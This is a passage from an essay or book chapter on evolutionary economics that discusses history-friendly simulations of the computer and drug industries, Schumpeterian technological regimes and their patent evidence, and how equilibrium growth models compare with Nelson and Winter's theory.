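Nelson and Winter's own later models dealt with particular firms and techniques, though past rather than future ones. In the late 1990s they joined two Italian economists, Franco Malerba and Luigi Orsenigo, to simulate the histories of single industries. In *History-Friendly models*, Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2001) shared the worry that reproducing broad patterns, as earlier evolutionary models had done, was too easy a test. The history of one industry is harder to reproduce because it is a particular sequence of events.

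### The history-friendly method

A history-friendly model starts from an explanation that historians have given in words, such as that IBM dominated large computers because its customers were reluctant to switch. The modellers turn each proposed cause into a rule or an equation. They choose settings that reflect the historians' account, run the simulation many times and check whether the main events occur in the right order. Then they remove or alter one cause. Malerba, Nelson and colleagues write in *Innovation and the Evolution of Industries* that the model should then produce a distinctly different pattern. If the simulated computer industry develops in the same way without customers' reluctance to switch, that counts against the historians' explanation.

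The modellers try to reproduce the broad pattern of an industry's history rather than exact figures. A simulation of the computer industry succeeds if a dominant firm appears early and survives later upheavals, even if its market share in a given year is wrong. Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Public Policies and Changing Boundaries of Firms in a "History Friendly" Model*, say that they choose settings with plausible orders of magnitude and keep them consistent with one another, without calibrating them in detail.

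Malerba, Orsenigo and Winter (1999), in *'History-friendly' models of industry evolution*, claimed only that the first model showed the historians' theory was consistent when written as equations and could generate the facts it was meant to explain. This is useful to know because a theory with several interacting causes may not imply what its author thinks. But it does not show that those causes were the real ones.

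### How the computer model works

The simulation begins with a few firms, six in the standard version, that try to design a computer using transistors. Each receives a random sum from investors and a random direction of research, which determines how it divides its effort between improving performance and lowering cost. A firm fails if it runs out of money before it has a computer that anyone will buy. Firms that succeed charge a mark-up over cost and spend fixed shares of their profits on research and advertising. Research spending and experience improve a firm's computers, but progress slows as the firm approaches the limit of what transistors allow.

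There are two groups of buyers. Large organizations care mostly about performance and buy mainframes, the big central computers of the period. Small users care mostly about price, and no transistor machine is cheap enough for them. Buyers also respond to advertising and to what others have bought. Leaving out some small constants that give newcomers a chance, the rule is

chance of choosing a computer = c × meritᵃ × market shareᵇ × advertisingᵈ

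where merit combines performance and cheapness, and c makes the chances add up to 1. The exponent b measures brand loyalty. Suppose the leader has 80 percent of the market, and a rival with 20 percent sells a machine with 20 percent more merit. Advertising is equal and a is 1. If b is 0, the rival wins about 55 percent of new sales. If b is 1, it wins 23 percent, so it gains ground slowly, as in the replicator equation with merit as fitness. If b is 1.5, it wins only 13 percent and falls further behind, although its machine is better.

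Microprocessors become available at a date the modellers choose. New firms use them to build mainframes or to open up a market for personal computers. An established firm is more likely to notice the new technology when the newcomers have made good progress and it is close to the limit of what transistors can do. Switching to microprocessors costs the firm money and makes much of its experience useless. Once the personal computer market is large enough relative to the mainframe market, the firm can set up a division to sell personal computers. The division receives part of the parent's budget and skills, starts with a design of average quality and picks a new direction of research at random. The modellers based these rules on what IBM did.

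With the standard settings, one firm soon has 80 to 90 percent of the mainframe market and keeps it after microprocessors arrive. It later gains a substantial share of the personal computer market but does not dominate it, because the modellers made brand loyalty weaker there. They did this because many rival personal computers ran the same software as IBM's, so customers could switch easily.

The simulated firms differ at the start only by luck, so the model can explain why some firm came to dominate mainframes but not why that firm was IBM. Usselman traced IBM's success to abilities it had before computers existed.

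### Changing one cause at a time

When Malerba and colleagues made buyers in their model give less weight to market share, the mainframe market became much less concentrated. When they made the microprocessor arrive earlier, newcomers entered before any firm dominated, and the mainframe leader never gained a significant share of personal computers. Making research spending and advertising more productive, and experience less important, barely raised the leader's share. The leader came to dominate both markets only when its personal computer division was also cheaper to set up and could receive more money from the parent firm.

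The modellers also tried a strategy in which the new division kept the parent's designs and direction of research. IBM's approach of starting afresh gained market share faster at first, but the inheriting division caught up and finished slightly ahead. The alternative did much worse when they made personal computers differ more from mainframes.

In *History friendly models*, Capone, Malerba and colleagues (2019) reviewed twenty years of this work and ran a new experiment, raising the number of firms that try to build transistor computers from 6 to as many as 100. A dominant firm emerged regardless of the number, but it was more likely to be a newcomer using microprocessors when more transistor firms had started. Across all the runs analysed, a transistor firm won about three quarters of the time. The number of transistor firms at the start and the state of the market when the first newcomer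 began selling mainframes were together enough to predict the type of winner in 96 percent of runs. Newcomers did best when concentration was low and the leader was still far from the limit of its technology. The leader was also more vulnerable when it had a close rival.

### Breaking up the leader

In another set of runs, an antitrust authority split the mainframe leader in two some time after its share reached 75 percent. Each new firm received half of the money, engineers and accumulated advertising, and both kept the leader's current design. The result depended on how long the authority waited.

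| Break-up after | Mainframes | Personal computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Soon concentrated again, though less than without a break-up | Less concentrated; both halves enter |
| 5 years | A new leader takes longer to emerge; concentration ends lower but still high | Less concentrated; both halves enter |
| 10 years | One half takes over; concentration about as high as without a break-up | Less concentrated; one half enters |
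| 20 years | Two large firms share the market | Less concentrated; one half enters |

When the authority intervened after one year, it was usually splitting a firm that had no competitors yet. After ten years, both halves were much larger than their rivals, and whichever half got ahead earned more, spent more on research and increased its lead. After twenty years, so little remained to discover that neither half could get far ahead of the other. If one half kept all the customers' loyalty, it quickly regained a dominant position, but without brand loyalty the market did not become concentrated again.

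Helping new firms was little more effective. Malerba and colleagues simulated supporting firms before their first sale, supporting small firms after it, and creating additional firms. In most runs, only extremely large support reduced concentration. In *Competition and industrial policies in a 'history friendly' model* (2001), Malerba and Orsenigo concluded that antitrust and entry policy could have done little to prevent the rise of a dominant mainframe firm. If customers had been less locked in, these policies would have reduced concentration more, but the same firm would still have led the market, with less power.

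That conclusion is too strong as a verdict on antitrust policy, because the simulated authority can only split a firm in half. The American government's lawsuit against IBM, which ended in 1982, never broke up the company, but Malerba and colleagues credit it with pushing IBM to sell its software and peripheral equipment separately. The model has no software industry that could have benefited from such a change. It also lacks a good measure of whether buyers gain from competition. In the simulations, a monopolist charged a higher mark-up but also spent more on research, so prices and performance were much the same with or without a monopoly.

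### Adding the makers of components

In the 2006 extension, computer firms can make their own components or buy them. They are more likely to make them when the technology is mature and when they are large compared with the biggest supplier, because larger firms can afford more research. They are more likely to buy when a supplier's components are better than their own. Suppliers also sell to other customers, such as the armed forces and makers of consumer electronics.

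On average over 100 runs, the mainframe leader soon starts making its own transistors. New suppliers appear when integrated circuits arrive, but their other customers buy too little for them to grow large, and the leader goes on making its own components. Microprocessors have a much bigger outside market, and the new makers of personal computers buy them too. One supplier grows large enough to outdo the mainframe firm's own engineers, so the firm begins to buy its microprocessors. IBM and Intel went through roughly this sequence. The dominant supplier also helps to keep the personal computer market competitive, since every maker can buy the same microprocessor.

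In this version, splitting a leader once it reached 70 percent of the market had no lasting effect. Doubling the number of new firms at each change of technology also made little difference. Adding twelve firms every twenty years reduced concentration in microprocessors but not in mainframes. Removing brand loyalty reduced concentration sharply but made mainframes worse, because no firm was big enough to pay for as much research. When the government bought components from the best supplier for five years, components improved and some computer firms stopped making their own, but the effect faded once the purchases ended.

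The two versions can lead to opposite policy conclusions. In the first, breaking up the mainframe leader made the personal computer market more competitive. In one exercise with the second, the breakup created a monopoly in personal computers and drove the independent component makers out of business. Malerba and colleagues obtained this result by assuming that a successor firm's reputation would make buyers of personal computers more loyal, and that component makers had no outside customers.

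### Why no drug company dominates

Drug companies also spend heavily on research, but none has held a position like IBM's. Malerba and Orsenigo (2006), in *Biotechnologies et industrie pharmaceutique*, attribute this to how companies find drugs and to the division of the market into many diseases. For several decades after the Second World War, companies relied on random screening, testing thousands of compounds in test tubes and on animals, often without knowing why a compound might work. About one in 5,000 of the compounds they discovered reached the market.

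In the pharmaceutical model, firms pick molecules at random, patent the promising ones, and then spend money on development without knowing how good the drug will be. A patent protects the molecule and similar ones for a fixed time, after which other firms may copy it. Some firms put more effort into discovering drugs and others into imitating and marketing them. A successful drug brings in money for more research, but it does not otherwise help the firm find the next one. Each disease is also a separate market, so an ulcer drug does not attract customers who need a drug for Alzheimer's disease.

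A firm can therefore dominate the treatment of one disease and remain a small part of the industry. Economists often measure concentration by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly. If 20 firms each monopolized ten of 200 equally large markets, the index would be 1 in every market but only 0.05 for the industry. Some firms still become large by finding a very successful drug or entering many markets.

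From the 1970s, molecular biology gave researchers a better idea of where to look for new drugs. In the model, new biotechnology firms enter with this knowledge, but each is specialized and most lack the money to develop and sell what they find. Established companies learn the new science slowly but have money and sales staff. The two often agree that the biotechnology firm will do the research and the large company will fund it, sell the drug and pay royalties.

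Malerba and Orsenigo varied demand, costs, economies of scale and the number of opportunities for discovery. Apart from higher costs, they had trouble finding a change that greatly increased concentration or allowed biotechnology firms to displace the established companies. They did not vary patent strength in this study, so it does not show how much the low concentration depends on patents expiring.

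Capone and colleagues used a version of the model with 200 markets to compare ways of supporting research. When every firm received enough money to double its early research spending, firms found products for 60 percent more markets. The same subsidy had almost no effect when given only late in the industry's life. Favouring firms with a good record increased the number of markets with a product by about 10 percent, while steering research towards the markets with the most customers reduced it by 15 percent, because firms neglected the others. The comparison is uneven because the subsidy added money, while the other two policies only changed the odds of discovery.

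The ranking also depended on the number of markets. With 20 markets instead of 200 and the same number of possible products, firms soon found every market under all the policies tested. Steering then produced the most new products, but also more concentration.

### How much the models explain

The modellers knew how each industry's history had turned out when they chose their settings, and they wrote some of that history into the rules. They set the date when the microprocessor arrives, and established firms enter the personal computer market the way IBM did. Malerba and Orsenigo reject the common complaint that a simulation with enough settings can produce any result. They argue that each setting belongs to a particular mechanism, and that the mechanisms affect one another. For example, a modeller can set how fast public knowledge grows, but not how fast products improve, because that also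 depends on firms' research, which depends on their profits. Adjusting one mechanism to get a desired result may therefore spoil another result.

This is a good answer to the claim that such models can fit anything, but the modellers needed to fit only a few broad events. It would help to draw thousands of plausible combinations of settings at random and count how many produce the known history. If most did, the particular causes historians proposed would matter less than they thought. If very few did, the history would depend on settings that nobody has measured accurately.

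In the computer model, different causes can have the same result. Weaker brand loyalty reduced concentration in one experiment, but Malerba and colleagues found that a dominant firm still tended to emerge when buyers paid more attention to merit. The firm with the best machine then won most of the sales and used the profits to stay ahead. A market with less loyal customers could even end up more concentrated. IBM's dominance alone therefore does not show that brand loyalty caused it. Better evidence would be records of why customers stayed with IBM and how many left when a rival offered a better machine.

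The method is more useful when historians disagree about causes. Thomas Brenner and Johann Peter Murmann used it to study why German firms led the world in synthetic dyes before the First World War. Capone and colleagues report that the simulations pointed mainly to Germany's responsive universities, and less to the firms' existing skills or the country's late adoption of patents.

Capone and Li (2021), in *History-Friendly Modeling*, counted just 42 such studies published by the end of 2020, including some that only discuss the method. They accept that staying close to one industry's history makes the results less general. They also discuss the objection that changing one cause while holding everything else fixed treats history as mechanical and leaves no room for people's decisions. They reply that modellers should study only turning points where events could easily have gone differently,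 and that using a formal model does not require a belief in determinism. That is reasonable, but it can still be unrealistic to change only one cause. An earlier microprocessor, for example, would have required earlier advances in chip-making, which would also have changed the transistor computers it competed with.

None of these experiments predicts anything that had not yet happened. Capone and colleagues plan to extend the method to new industries, to services and to firms that behave more strategically, but their plans do not include forecasts. One could test the method by fixing the model's rules using the computer and drug industries, measuring brand loyalty and the number of separate markets in a third industry, and predicting that industry's concentration before looking at the actual figure.

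### What equilibrium models could also have shown

The explanation for low concentration in the drug industry does not require an evolutionary theory. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, had already analysed the industry as many separate markets with a lottery-like search for products, and Malerba and Orsenigo acknowledge the similarity. Sutton's theory assumes that some firm will fill any profitable opening, but firms in the simulation miss many markets. Subsidies raised the number of markets found by 60 percent, and there were only 200 markets in total, so firms without subsidies must have found 125 or fewer. But optimizing firms might also leave markets unexplored if random search cost more than they expected to earn.

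Equilibrium models can also produce a dominant computer firm, from brand loyalty or from research that becomes more profitable as a firm sells more. They can also explain why the leader was slow to adopt microprocessors, since new machines would have taken sales from its old ones. Malerba and colleagues name Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald's 1993 model of an industry's life cycle as a neoclassical forerunner of their approach.

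The two kinds of theory differ more when something takes firms by surprise. In dynamic equilibrium theory, a mainframe leader would know that the authority steps in at 75 percent and might stop growing at 74. The simulated leader grows past the limit and loses half its business. The results on the timing of break-ups depend on this lack of foresight, so an equilibrium model with the same rules would not produce them, though it might more accurately describe a company with good legal advice. The simulation can also show what happens to a firm that keeps following the worse way of entering personal computers, whereas optimizing firms would choose the better one.

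The shift from making components to buying them is a less clear-cut case. An equilibrium model could include it, but working out the best decisions for many different firms in two linked industries, through three generations of technology, would be very difficult. Simulation is more practical here, but that isn't evidence that firms follow routines. To get such evidence, the modellers would have to replace the firms' fixed rules for research, pricing and adoption with optimizing ones and see whether the industry's history changed, which none of the experiments described here did.

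## Why some industries are renewed by entrants and others by incumbents

Industries differ greatly in who innovates, and experiments that simulate one industry at a time cannot show why. In furniture, for instance, new firms supply many of the new ideas, while in organic chemicals most come from companies with a long record of innovation. Schumpeter described both patterns. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), outsiders start new firms that innovate and drive out the old ones. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), large companies innovate routinely in their research laboratories.

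Schumpeter mostly saw these patterns as stages of history and expected giant firms to make the entrepreneur obsolete. But Winter pointed out in *Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes* (1983, final version 1984) that individual entrepreneurs still flourish in some industries. He called the patterns entrepreneurial and routinized, and proposed that an industry's pattern depends on its technological regime, the conditions under which its firms learn. Many later writers call the patterns Schumpeter Mark I and Mark II.

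### What makes up a regime

Breschi, Malerba and Orsenigo (2000), in *Technological Regimes and Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation*, define a regime by four conditions:

- Opportunity is how likely a firm is to find something new for a given amount spent on search.
- Appropriability is how well a firm can protect a finding from imitators, for instance by patents or secrecy.
- Cumulativeness is how far new findings build on earlier ones, which gives past innovators a head start.
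- The knowledge base is the kind of knowledge that innovators draw on, which may be general, like basic science, or specific to certain products, like much of engineering.

Strong protection against imitation and cumulative learning should favour established firms. Reliance on basic science should too, because a company needs trained researchers before it can use a new result in chemistry. Abundant opportunities could favour either group. They give newcomers untried ideas to pursue, but if each success makes the next one easier and rivals cannot copy it, they may put the leader further ahead. The theory's predictions about opportunity are therefore harder to refute than its predictions about the other conditions.

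### Winter's two simulated industries

In Winter's model, firms make a single product and compete by raising their output per unit of capital. As in his earlier models with Nelson, firms pay for research and imitation, and profitable ones expand. Unlike those models, this one also lets new firms enter. Knowledge outside the industry improves by 4 percent a year, and in both regimes an outsider has a potentially useful idea about once every five years. The outsider starts a firm if the idea looks profitable at the current price. Imitators can also enter.

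Research is ten times as productive in the routinized regime as in the entrepreneurial regime. In the entrepreneurial regime, outsiders do a lot of relevant research but seldom succeed. In the routinized regime, they do a tenth as much, but each dollar they spend is ten times as likely to produce an innovation. Firms inside the industry have the same odds per dollar as outsiders in each regime.

The regimes also differ in how much of a firm's method an innovation replaces. In the entrepreneurial regime it replaces the whole method, so an entrant can do as well with an idea as anyone else. In the routinized regime an idea is only one ingredient, and typically

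new productivity = √(productivity of the idea × productivity of the existing method)

An entrant has no method of its own and must use public knowledge, which gives a productivity of 0.133. After about 27 years, a typical idea is worth 0.40. An established firm with a productivity of 0.36 that finds such an idea reaches √(0.40 × 0.36), or 0.38, while an entrant with the same idea reaches only √(0.40 × 0.133), or 0.23. At a price that just covered the established firm's old production costs, the entrant would recover less than two thirds of its production costs.

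Winter ran each regime once, for 40 simulated years, starting from the same founding firm.

| | Entrepreneurial | Routinized |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of innovations | Two from entrants for each one from established firms | Almost 23 from established firms for each one from entrants |
| Final research spending | 1.5% of sales | 4.4% of sales |
| Final share of largest firm | 16% | 39% |
| Average age of three largest firms | About 15 years | Over 32 years |

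The entrepreneurial industry was less fragmented ten years before the end of the period, when its leader had more than half the market. By the end, a firm less than two years old had a method 28 percent more productive than the leader's. In the routinized industry, no entrant brought an innovation after about the ninth year.

Productivity ended higher and the price lower in the routinized industry, but Winter had made research ten times as productive there, so this isn't evidence that large firms innovate better. The ratio of established firms' innovations to entrants' is more informative. It was roughly 45 times as high in the routinized run, far more than the tenfold difference he had built in. Established firms came to spend more on research there, and their progress kept newcomers out of the market. Firms with below-average returns sometimes moved their research spending towards the industry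 average, with random variations, and the more profitable firms grew, but no firm calculated the best amount to spend. With one run per regime, we can't tell how much of the gap was luck, and Winter offered the runs only as numerical examples.

### The survival of new firms

*New-Firm Survival and the Technological Regime* (Audretsch, 1991) compared ten-year survival rates across 295 manufacturing industries for more than 11,000 firms founded in 1976. New firms survived more often in industries where small firms did more of the innovating.

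The theory does not clearly predict high survival among new firms in an entrepreneurial regime. High survival seems to fit the idea that such a regime helps newcomers, but in Winter's simulation of one, later entrants displaced earlier ones, and only one firm from the early years lasted to the end. Audretsch also identified the regime partly by who innovates, which is what a regime is supposed to explain.

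His study compared whole industries, so it could not account for differences between individual businesses, such as size. Audretsch and Mahmood (1995), in *New Firm Survival*, therefore followed more than 12,000 establishments. A high-technology environment reduced their chances of survival, so a highly innovative industry is not necessarily safe for new firms.

### The same technology in different countries

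In *Are Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation Country Specific, Technology Specific or Both?*, Malerba and Orsenigo (1994) examined about 417,000 European patents from 1978 to 1991, held by firms in the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and Italy, and sorted them into 49 technology classes. For each class in each country, they measured the top four firms' share of patents, how much the ranking of firms changed between 1978–85 and 1986–91, and the share of patents in the later period that went to firms new to the class.

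In furniture, newcomers' share ranged from 62 percent in Germany to 84 percent in Italy, while in organic chemicals it ranged from 2 percent in Germany to 19 percent in Italy. The share differed more between these technologies than between countries, even though the countries have different banks, universities and labour laws. If such institutions mostly determined who innovates, the opposite should be true. Malerba and Orsenigo conclude that technology largely shapes the pattern. They reached the same conclusion in *Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation* (1995), using data for 1968–86 on the four European countries.

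The similarity between countries has limits. In agricultural machinery, newcomers' share ranged from 13 percent in Germany to 97 percent in Japan, although Malerba and Orsenigo list this class as routinized everywhere. On a score that combined their main measures, the correlation across classes was only 0.03 between Japan and Germany and 0.28 between Japan and Britain. Some of these differences may be artifacts of the data, since several large Japanese companies patented under the names of their divisions, and a single firm, YKK, filed a very large share of Japanese clothing patents.

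Patents also measure innovation unevenly, because firms in some industries patent nearly everything and firms in others patent very little. Comparing the same technology across countries does not solve this problem. Suppose furniture makers everywhere patent about once in ten years. Many that had been innovating all along would have no patent from 1978–85 and would look like newcomers when they filed one later. Chemical companies that patent every year would look like steady innovators. If firms in an industry have the same patenting habits everywhere, those habits could produce some of the similarity between countries.

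Prizes offer another way to measure innovation. Fontana, Nuvolari and colleagues (2012), in *Schumpeterian patterns of innovation and the sources of breakthrough inventions*, used the R&D 100 awards, which a magazine gives to outstanding inventions. They found that breakthroughs were more likely in fields with an entrepreneurial pattern, but they still relied on patents to decide which fields had that pattern.

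### Measuring the regime separately

Even if the similarity is real, it does not show that regimes cause it. An economist who infers a regime from the pattern of innovation cannot then use the regime to explain that pattern. Breschi and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity by using a survey of research managers at large European manufacturers. The managers rated, from 1 to 5, the importance of outside sources of knowledge, the effectiveness of patents and secrecy, the value of frequent improvements in deterring imitators, and the usefulness of various sciences. The researchers matched answers from 437 business units to patents in 26 technology classes in Germany, Britain and Italy.

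They combined concentration, stability and entry into one score, which was positive for a routinized pattern and negative for an entrepreneurial one. In 18 of the 26 classes, the sign was the same in every country with data. If each sign had been decided by a coin toss, we would expect the same sign across countries in only about eight classes.

Better protection, more cumulative learning and greater reliance on basic science were associated with a routinized pattern. An entrepreneurial pattern was more common with applied science and with more outside sources of knowledge, which Breschi and colleagues used to measure opportunity. These results agree with the theory, but the effects are modest. Moving from the lowest possible rating for protection to the highest lowered newcomers' share of patents by about 17 percentage points, while moving from Germany to Italy raised it by 27 points. The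 regime measures and country together explained 12 percent of the variance in the combined score.

The researchers calculated the combined score separately for each country, so it hides the large national differences. The same technologies are relatively open to newcomers across the countries, but how open they are differs by country.

The significance tests also overstate how certain the results are. All the business units in one class and country share a single pattern of innovation, so the 437 answers correspond to at most 73 separate outcomes. Managers' answers may also reflect their companies' success. A company that has led its market for decades may rate secrecy highly just because nobody has overtaken it.

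### Industries that change regime

Breschi and colleagues treated each regime as fixed for 14 years. But *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms* (Agarwal and Gort, 1996) showed that rates of entry and exit depend on how far a market has developed. Two industries with similar technology may therefore differ in these rates because one is older.

In *Regimes reloaded!* (2021), Fontana, Martinelli and Nuvolari repeated the analysis with 4.15 million patent families (groups of patents on the same invention) from 11 countries, first filed between 1977 and 2015. Patterns were again similar across countries, except in Japan and South Korea, where more concentration tended to go with more entry. In almost every country, innovation had become more routinized over time. Fontana and colleagues suggest this may be because many technologies matured together, or because Schumpeter's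 prediction about giant firms is coming true.

The link between regimes and patterns held up less well. In Germany, Britain and Italy, better protection still went with a routinized pattern. Greater opportunity did too, which was the opposite of the earlier result. Cumulativeness had no clear effect. The four regime measures together explained 9 percent of the variance. Some of the difference may come from cruder measures. For example, Fontana and colleagues judged protection by how many innovating firms had introduced something new to the whole market, which measures novelty at least as much as protection.

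A defender of the theory can reply that regimes change. Opportunities run out, and a new technology can reopen an industry to entrants, as the microprocessor did in the simulated histories of computing. The reply is reasonable, but researchers would have to measure the change in regime before the pattern of innovation changed. Otherwise they could explain any shift afterward by saying the regime must have changed.

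### Sutton's equilibrium alternative

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) and *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) also linked technology to concentration, but with an equilibrium theory. Suppose the firms in a market together earn $100 million before paying for research, and each must spend $10 million on research. The market has room for ten firms. If the market doubles and each firm's research costs stay the same, it has room for twenty. But if most buyers choose the best product, a larger market gives each firm a reason to spend more on improving its product. If each now spends $20 million, the market still has room for only ten.

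A market like this stays concentrated however large it becomes, unless buyers want many different products, as they do in the drug industry.

Sutton's argument also implies that the same technology should lead to similar concentration in different countries. He assumes only that firms fill every profitable opening and don't knowingly stay in a market at a loss. In his 1991 book, he compared 20 food and drink industries in the six countries that Malerba and Orsenigo later studied, and found that heavily advertised industries remained concentrated even in large markets.

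Static theory can explain part of the similarity between countries, since economies of scale in making a product are much the same everywhere. But it assumes that firms choose from a known set of methods, so it cannot explain who innovates or whether this decade's leading innovators will still lead in the next. The evolutionary economists deserve credit for asking these questions and collecting the evidence.

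However, the evidence does not favour their theory over dynamic equilibrium theory, because Breschi and colleagues took some of their predictions from equilibrium models, including one by Boyan Jovanovic, as well as from Winter's simulation. To separate the theories, economists could study how firms respond to a change of regime that they know is coming, such as a law that will strengthen patents in three years. Optimizing firms would start adjusting their research as soon as it paid to prepare, whereas Winter's firms would not change their research policies until their returns fell below the industry average.

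## Why the theory stayed marginal in economics

Few economists have looked for tests that would separate the two theories, and most of the people who cite Nelson and Winter's 1982 book now work in other fields. From 1983 to 1989, journals that the Web of Science database lists under economics cited the book 142 times, and business and management journals cited it 82 times. From 2006 to 2012, economics journals cited it 515 times and business and management journals 1,766 times. Business schools grew quickly between the two periods, but not nearly enough to explain a 21-fold rise in business and management citations. Even the economics count overstates the book's standing among economists, because the three economics journals that cited it most often, including the *Journal of Evolutionary Economics*, are outside the mainstream.

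Co-citation analysis, which counts how often later articles cite two works together, puts the book at the centre of evolutionary research in economics, sociology and management between 1986 and 2010. But researchers did not develop a body of closely related theory around it. Specialists in strategy, organizational learning or innovation policy cite the book but build mostly on work in their own fields. Evolutionary economists kept a stronger position in economics departments in Italy and Germany than in the United States.

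People who say that economics has become evolutionary usually mean something other than Nelson and Winter's theory. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, has a secure place in economics, and Vega Redondo's theorem about imitating firms belongs to it. But researchers in that field have had very little contact with followers of Nelson and Winter. Nelson makes a different claim, that many empirical economists hold an "implicit evolutionary perspective". As he notes, they may teach equilibrium theory, but when they write for general readers they describe innovation as the driving force of growth and stress the need for new firms. However, an economist who believed in equilibrium models of innovation would write the same things.

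### Selection among optimizing firms

Mainstream economists began to build such models in the year the book appeared. In Boyan Jovanovic's *Selection and the Evolution of Industry* (1982), new firms differ in efficiency, but each owner learns only from results how efficient the firm is. Suppose half of all new bakeries are efficient. An efficient bakery has a good year 70 percent of the time, and an inefficient one 30 percent of the time. After two good years, an owner can be 84 percent sure that the bakery is efficient, and expands. After two bad years, the chance is only 16 percent, and the owner may do best to close. Young firms therefore fail more often than old ones, and efficient firms come to dominate, even though every owner makes the best use of the evidence. Because each firm's efficiency never changes, turnover fades once owners know it.

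In Hugo Hopenhayn's *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (1992), each firm's efficiency rises and falls by chance. An owner closes the firm when the chance of recovery no longer justifies the overheads, and new firms enter until the expected profit just covers the cost of starting. The industry's price and total output can then stay the same indefinitely while individual firms grow, shrink and disappear.

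Marc Melitz applied this approach to foreign trade in 2003. In the bakery town, suppose selling in the next town costs a bakery $50,000 a year, however many loaves it sells there. Before paying that cost, Ames would earn $80,000 from the new market and Burke $30,000, so only Ames enters. It hires more bakers, wages rise, and Cole can no longer pay its rent. Output per baker goes up across the town, although no bakery has changed how it bakes. Nelson and Winter's market selection has the same result.

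Hopenhayn's and Melitz's equilibrium models even fit one finding better than the replicator equation does. In Dosi and colleagues' data, manufacturers grew after a rise in productivity but not because of a long-standing lead. Dosi and colleagues counted this against equilibrium models too. But in these two models, efficiency determines how large a firm is, so a firm that has been efficient for years is already at its most profitable size and expands only if it improves further. Still, neither theory accounts for most of the variation in growth.

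### Creative destruction in equilibrium

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992) did the same for Schumpeter's main idea. A firm with the best version of a product earns a profit until a newcomer invents a better one. Aghion and Howitt shared the 2025 economics prize for this work, and the scientific background to the prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), sets out a simple version. If the leading firm earns a profit of π a year, the interest rate is r, and the yearly chance that a newcomer replaces the firm is z, the firm is worth

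v = π × (1 + r) / (r + z)

With a profit of $10 million and an interest rate of 5 percent, a firm that nobody could ever replace would be worth $210 million. A 10 percent yearly risk of replacement cuts this to $70 million. Newcomers do research to win such a position, and they spend more until the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar on average. If they expect rapid innovation in future, the position is worth less and they spend less. This balance determines z, and growth follows from it:

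growth = z × improvement per innovation

If newcomers overtake a tenth of all products each year, and each innovation improves a product by 20 percent, the economy grows by 2 percent a year. With many products, growth is steady even though firms lose their markets at random.

Established firms do no research in this version, because a newcomer gains the whole profit on a better product, while the current leader gains only the increase over the profit it already earns. Every industry is therefore an extreme case of the entrepreneurial pattern. In later versions by Aghion, Howitt and others, firms advance one step at a time, and a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can overtake. The modellers justified this assumption by pointing to the tacit knowledge involved in research. When two rivals are level, tougher competition gives both a stronger reason to get ahead, but a firm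 far behind may give up because the reward is too distant. As competition increases, innovation can therefore rise at first and then fall.

The equilibrium approach also let economists ask whether there is too much research or too little. A newcomer counts the profit it takes from the old leader as a gain, though society gains nothing from the transfer, and this encourages too much research. But later inventors build on the newcomer's work without paying for it, which encourages too little. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that growth is too slow on balance. Economists cannot use Nelson and Winter's growth simulation to answer the question because it has no consumers whose gains and losses could be compared.

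More recent models explain how ideas spread. In Jesse Perla and Christopher Tonetti's *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (2014), a firm can either keep producing with its present method or stop and copy that of a randomly chosen producer. An unproductive firm gives up little by stopping and will probably find something better, so only the least productive firms search. Nelson and Winter's firms behave much the same way when they follow the rule of searching only if their profit rate is below 16 percent. But Perla and Tonetti's firms calculate the best point at which to start searching, and that point moves if search becomes cheaper. Evidence that struggling firms do most of the searching therefore does not establish satisficing.

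### What the equilibrium models leave out

A firm in these models is little more than a productivity number. The models leave out the bakers' habits and the truce over who works nights, and in Perla and Tonetti's model copying always succeeds. They therefore cannot explain why British Tabulating Machines failed to match IBM even when using IBM's own machines, or why Intel's plants got different results from the same recipe.

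Winter's basic objection to the textbook firm, that its options are given in advance, applies to these models too. In Aghion and Howitt's model, inventors don't know what the next invention will be, but they know how likely their research is to succeed and how large the improvement will be. A company considering a new kind of machine seldom knows either of these things.

The objection applies in part to Nelson and Winter's own simulation, which also has a fixed pool of techniques, although its firms do not know the odds of finding a good one. Average odds may be good enough for estimating how a research subsidy would affect growth over several decades, but they are less useful for predicting what a mainframe maker will do when someone invents the microprocessor.

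### The 2025 prize

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) states that half of the prize went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr and half to Aghion and Howitt jointly, "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth". The Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) called all three winners deserving but said the committee had overstated their achievement, because innovation-driven growth is not yet fully explained.

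According to the scientific background, the question of what drives technological change "was not formally addressed until the early 1990s", when Paul Romer published a model of deliberate innovation. But in 1976 Nelson, Winter and Schuette had published a formal model in which technical change came from firms' search. The statement is defensible only if "formally" means with optimizing firms in equilibrium. A footnote cites the 1982 book as an example of the schools inspired by Schumpeter's ideas, and explains that the discussion focuses more narrowly on how creative destruction can sustain growth. UNU-MERIT (2025), a research institute in Maastricht, gave more credit to Nelson, who died that year, naming him among those whose work the winners built on.

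The background also presents evidence that productivity in 159 American industries grew faster when more firms closed. Aghion and Howitt's theory and Nelson and Winter's theory both lead us to expect this, so the evidence is no more decisive than Winter's example of the missing hundred-dollar bills.

Mokyr's half of the prize rewarded ideas closer to Nelson and Winter's. Mokyr argues that Britain industrialized first partly because it had many mechanics who could make new inventions work, which takes different knowledge from inventing them. Mokyr and Ralf Meisenzahl studied 759 British inventors and engineers and found that about two thirds of those who mainly improved existing inventions had been apprentices. The prize committee evidently did not object to practical know-how as an explanation of growth, but Mokyr's evidence concerns individual craftsmen rather than how companies work.

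### Other explanations

Winter considers that distinction crucial. He says economists who follow Friedman feel entitled to ignore what happens inside firms. Management scholars can hardly ignore it, which helps explain why they welcomed the idea of routines, though they later argued about its basis in individuals. A 1997 article by David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen on "dynamic capabilities", meaning a firm's ability to rebuild its skills as conditions change, had over 22,000 citations when Winter checked.

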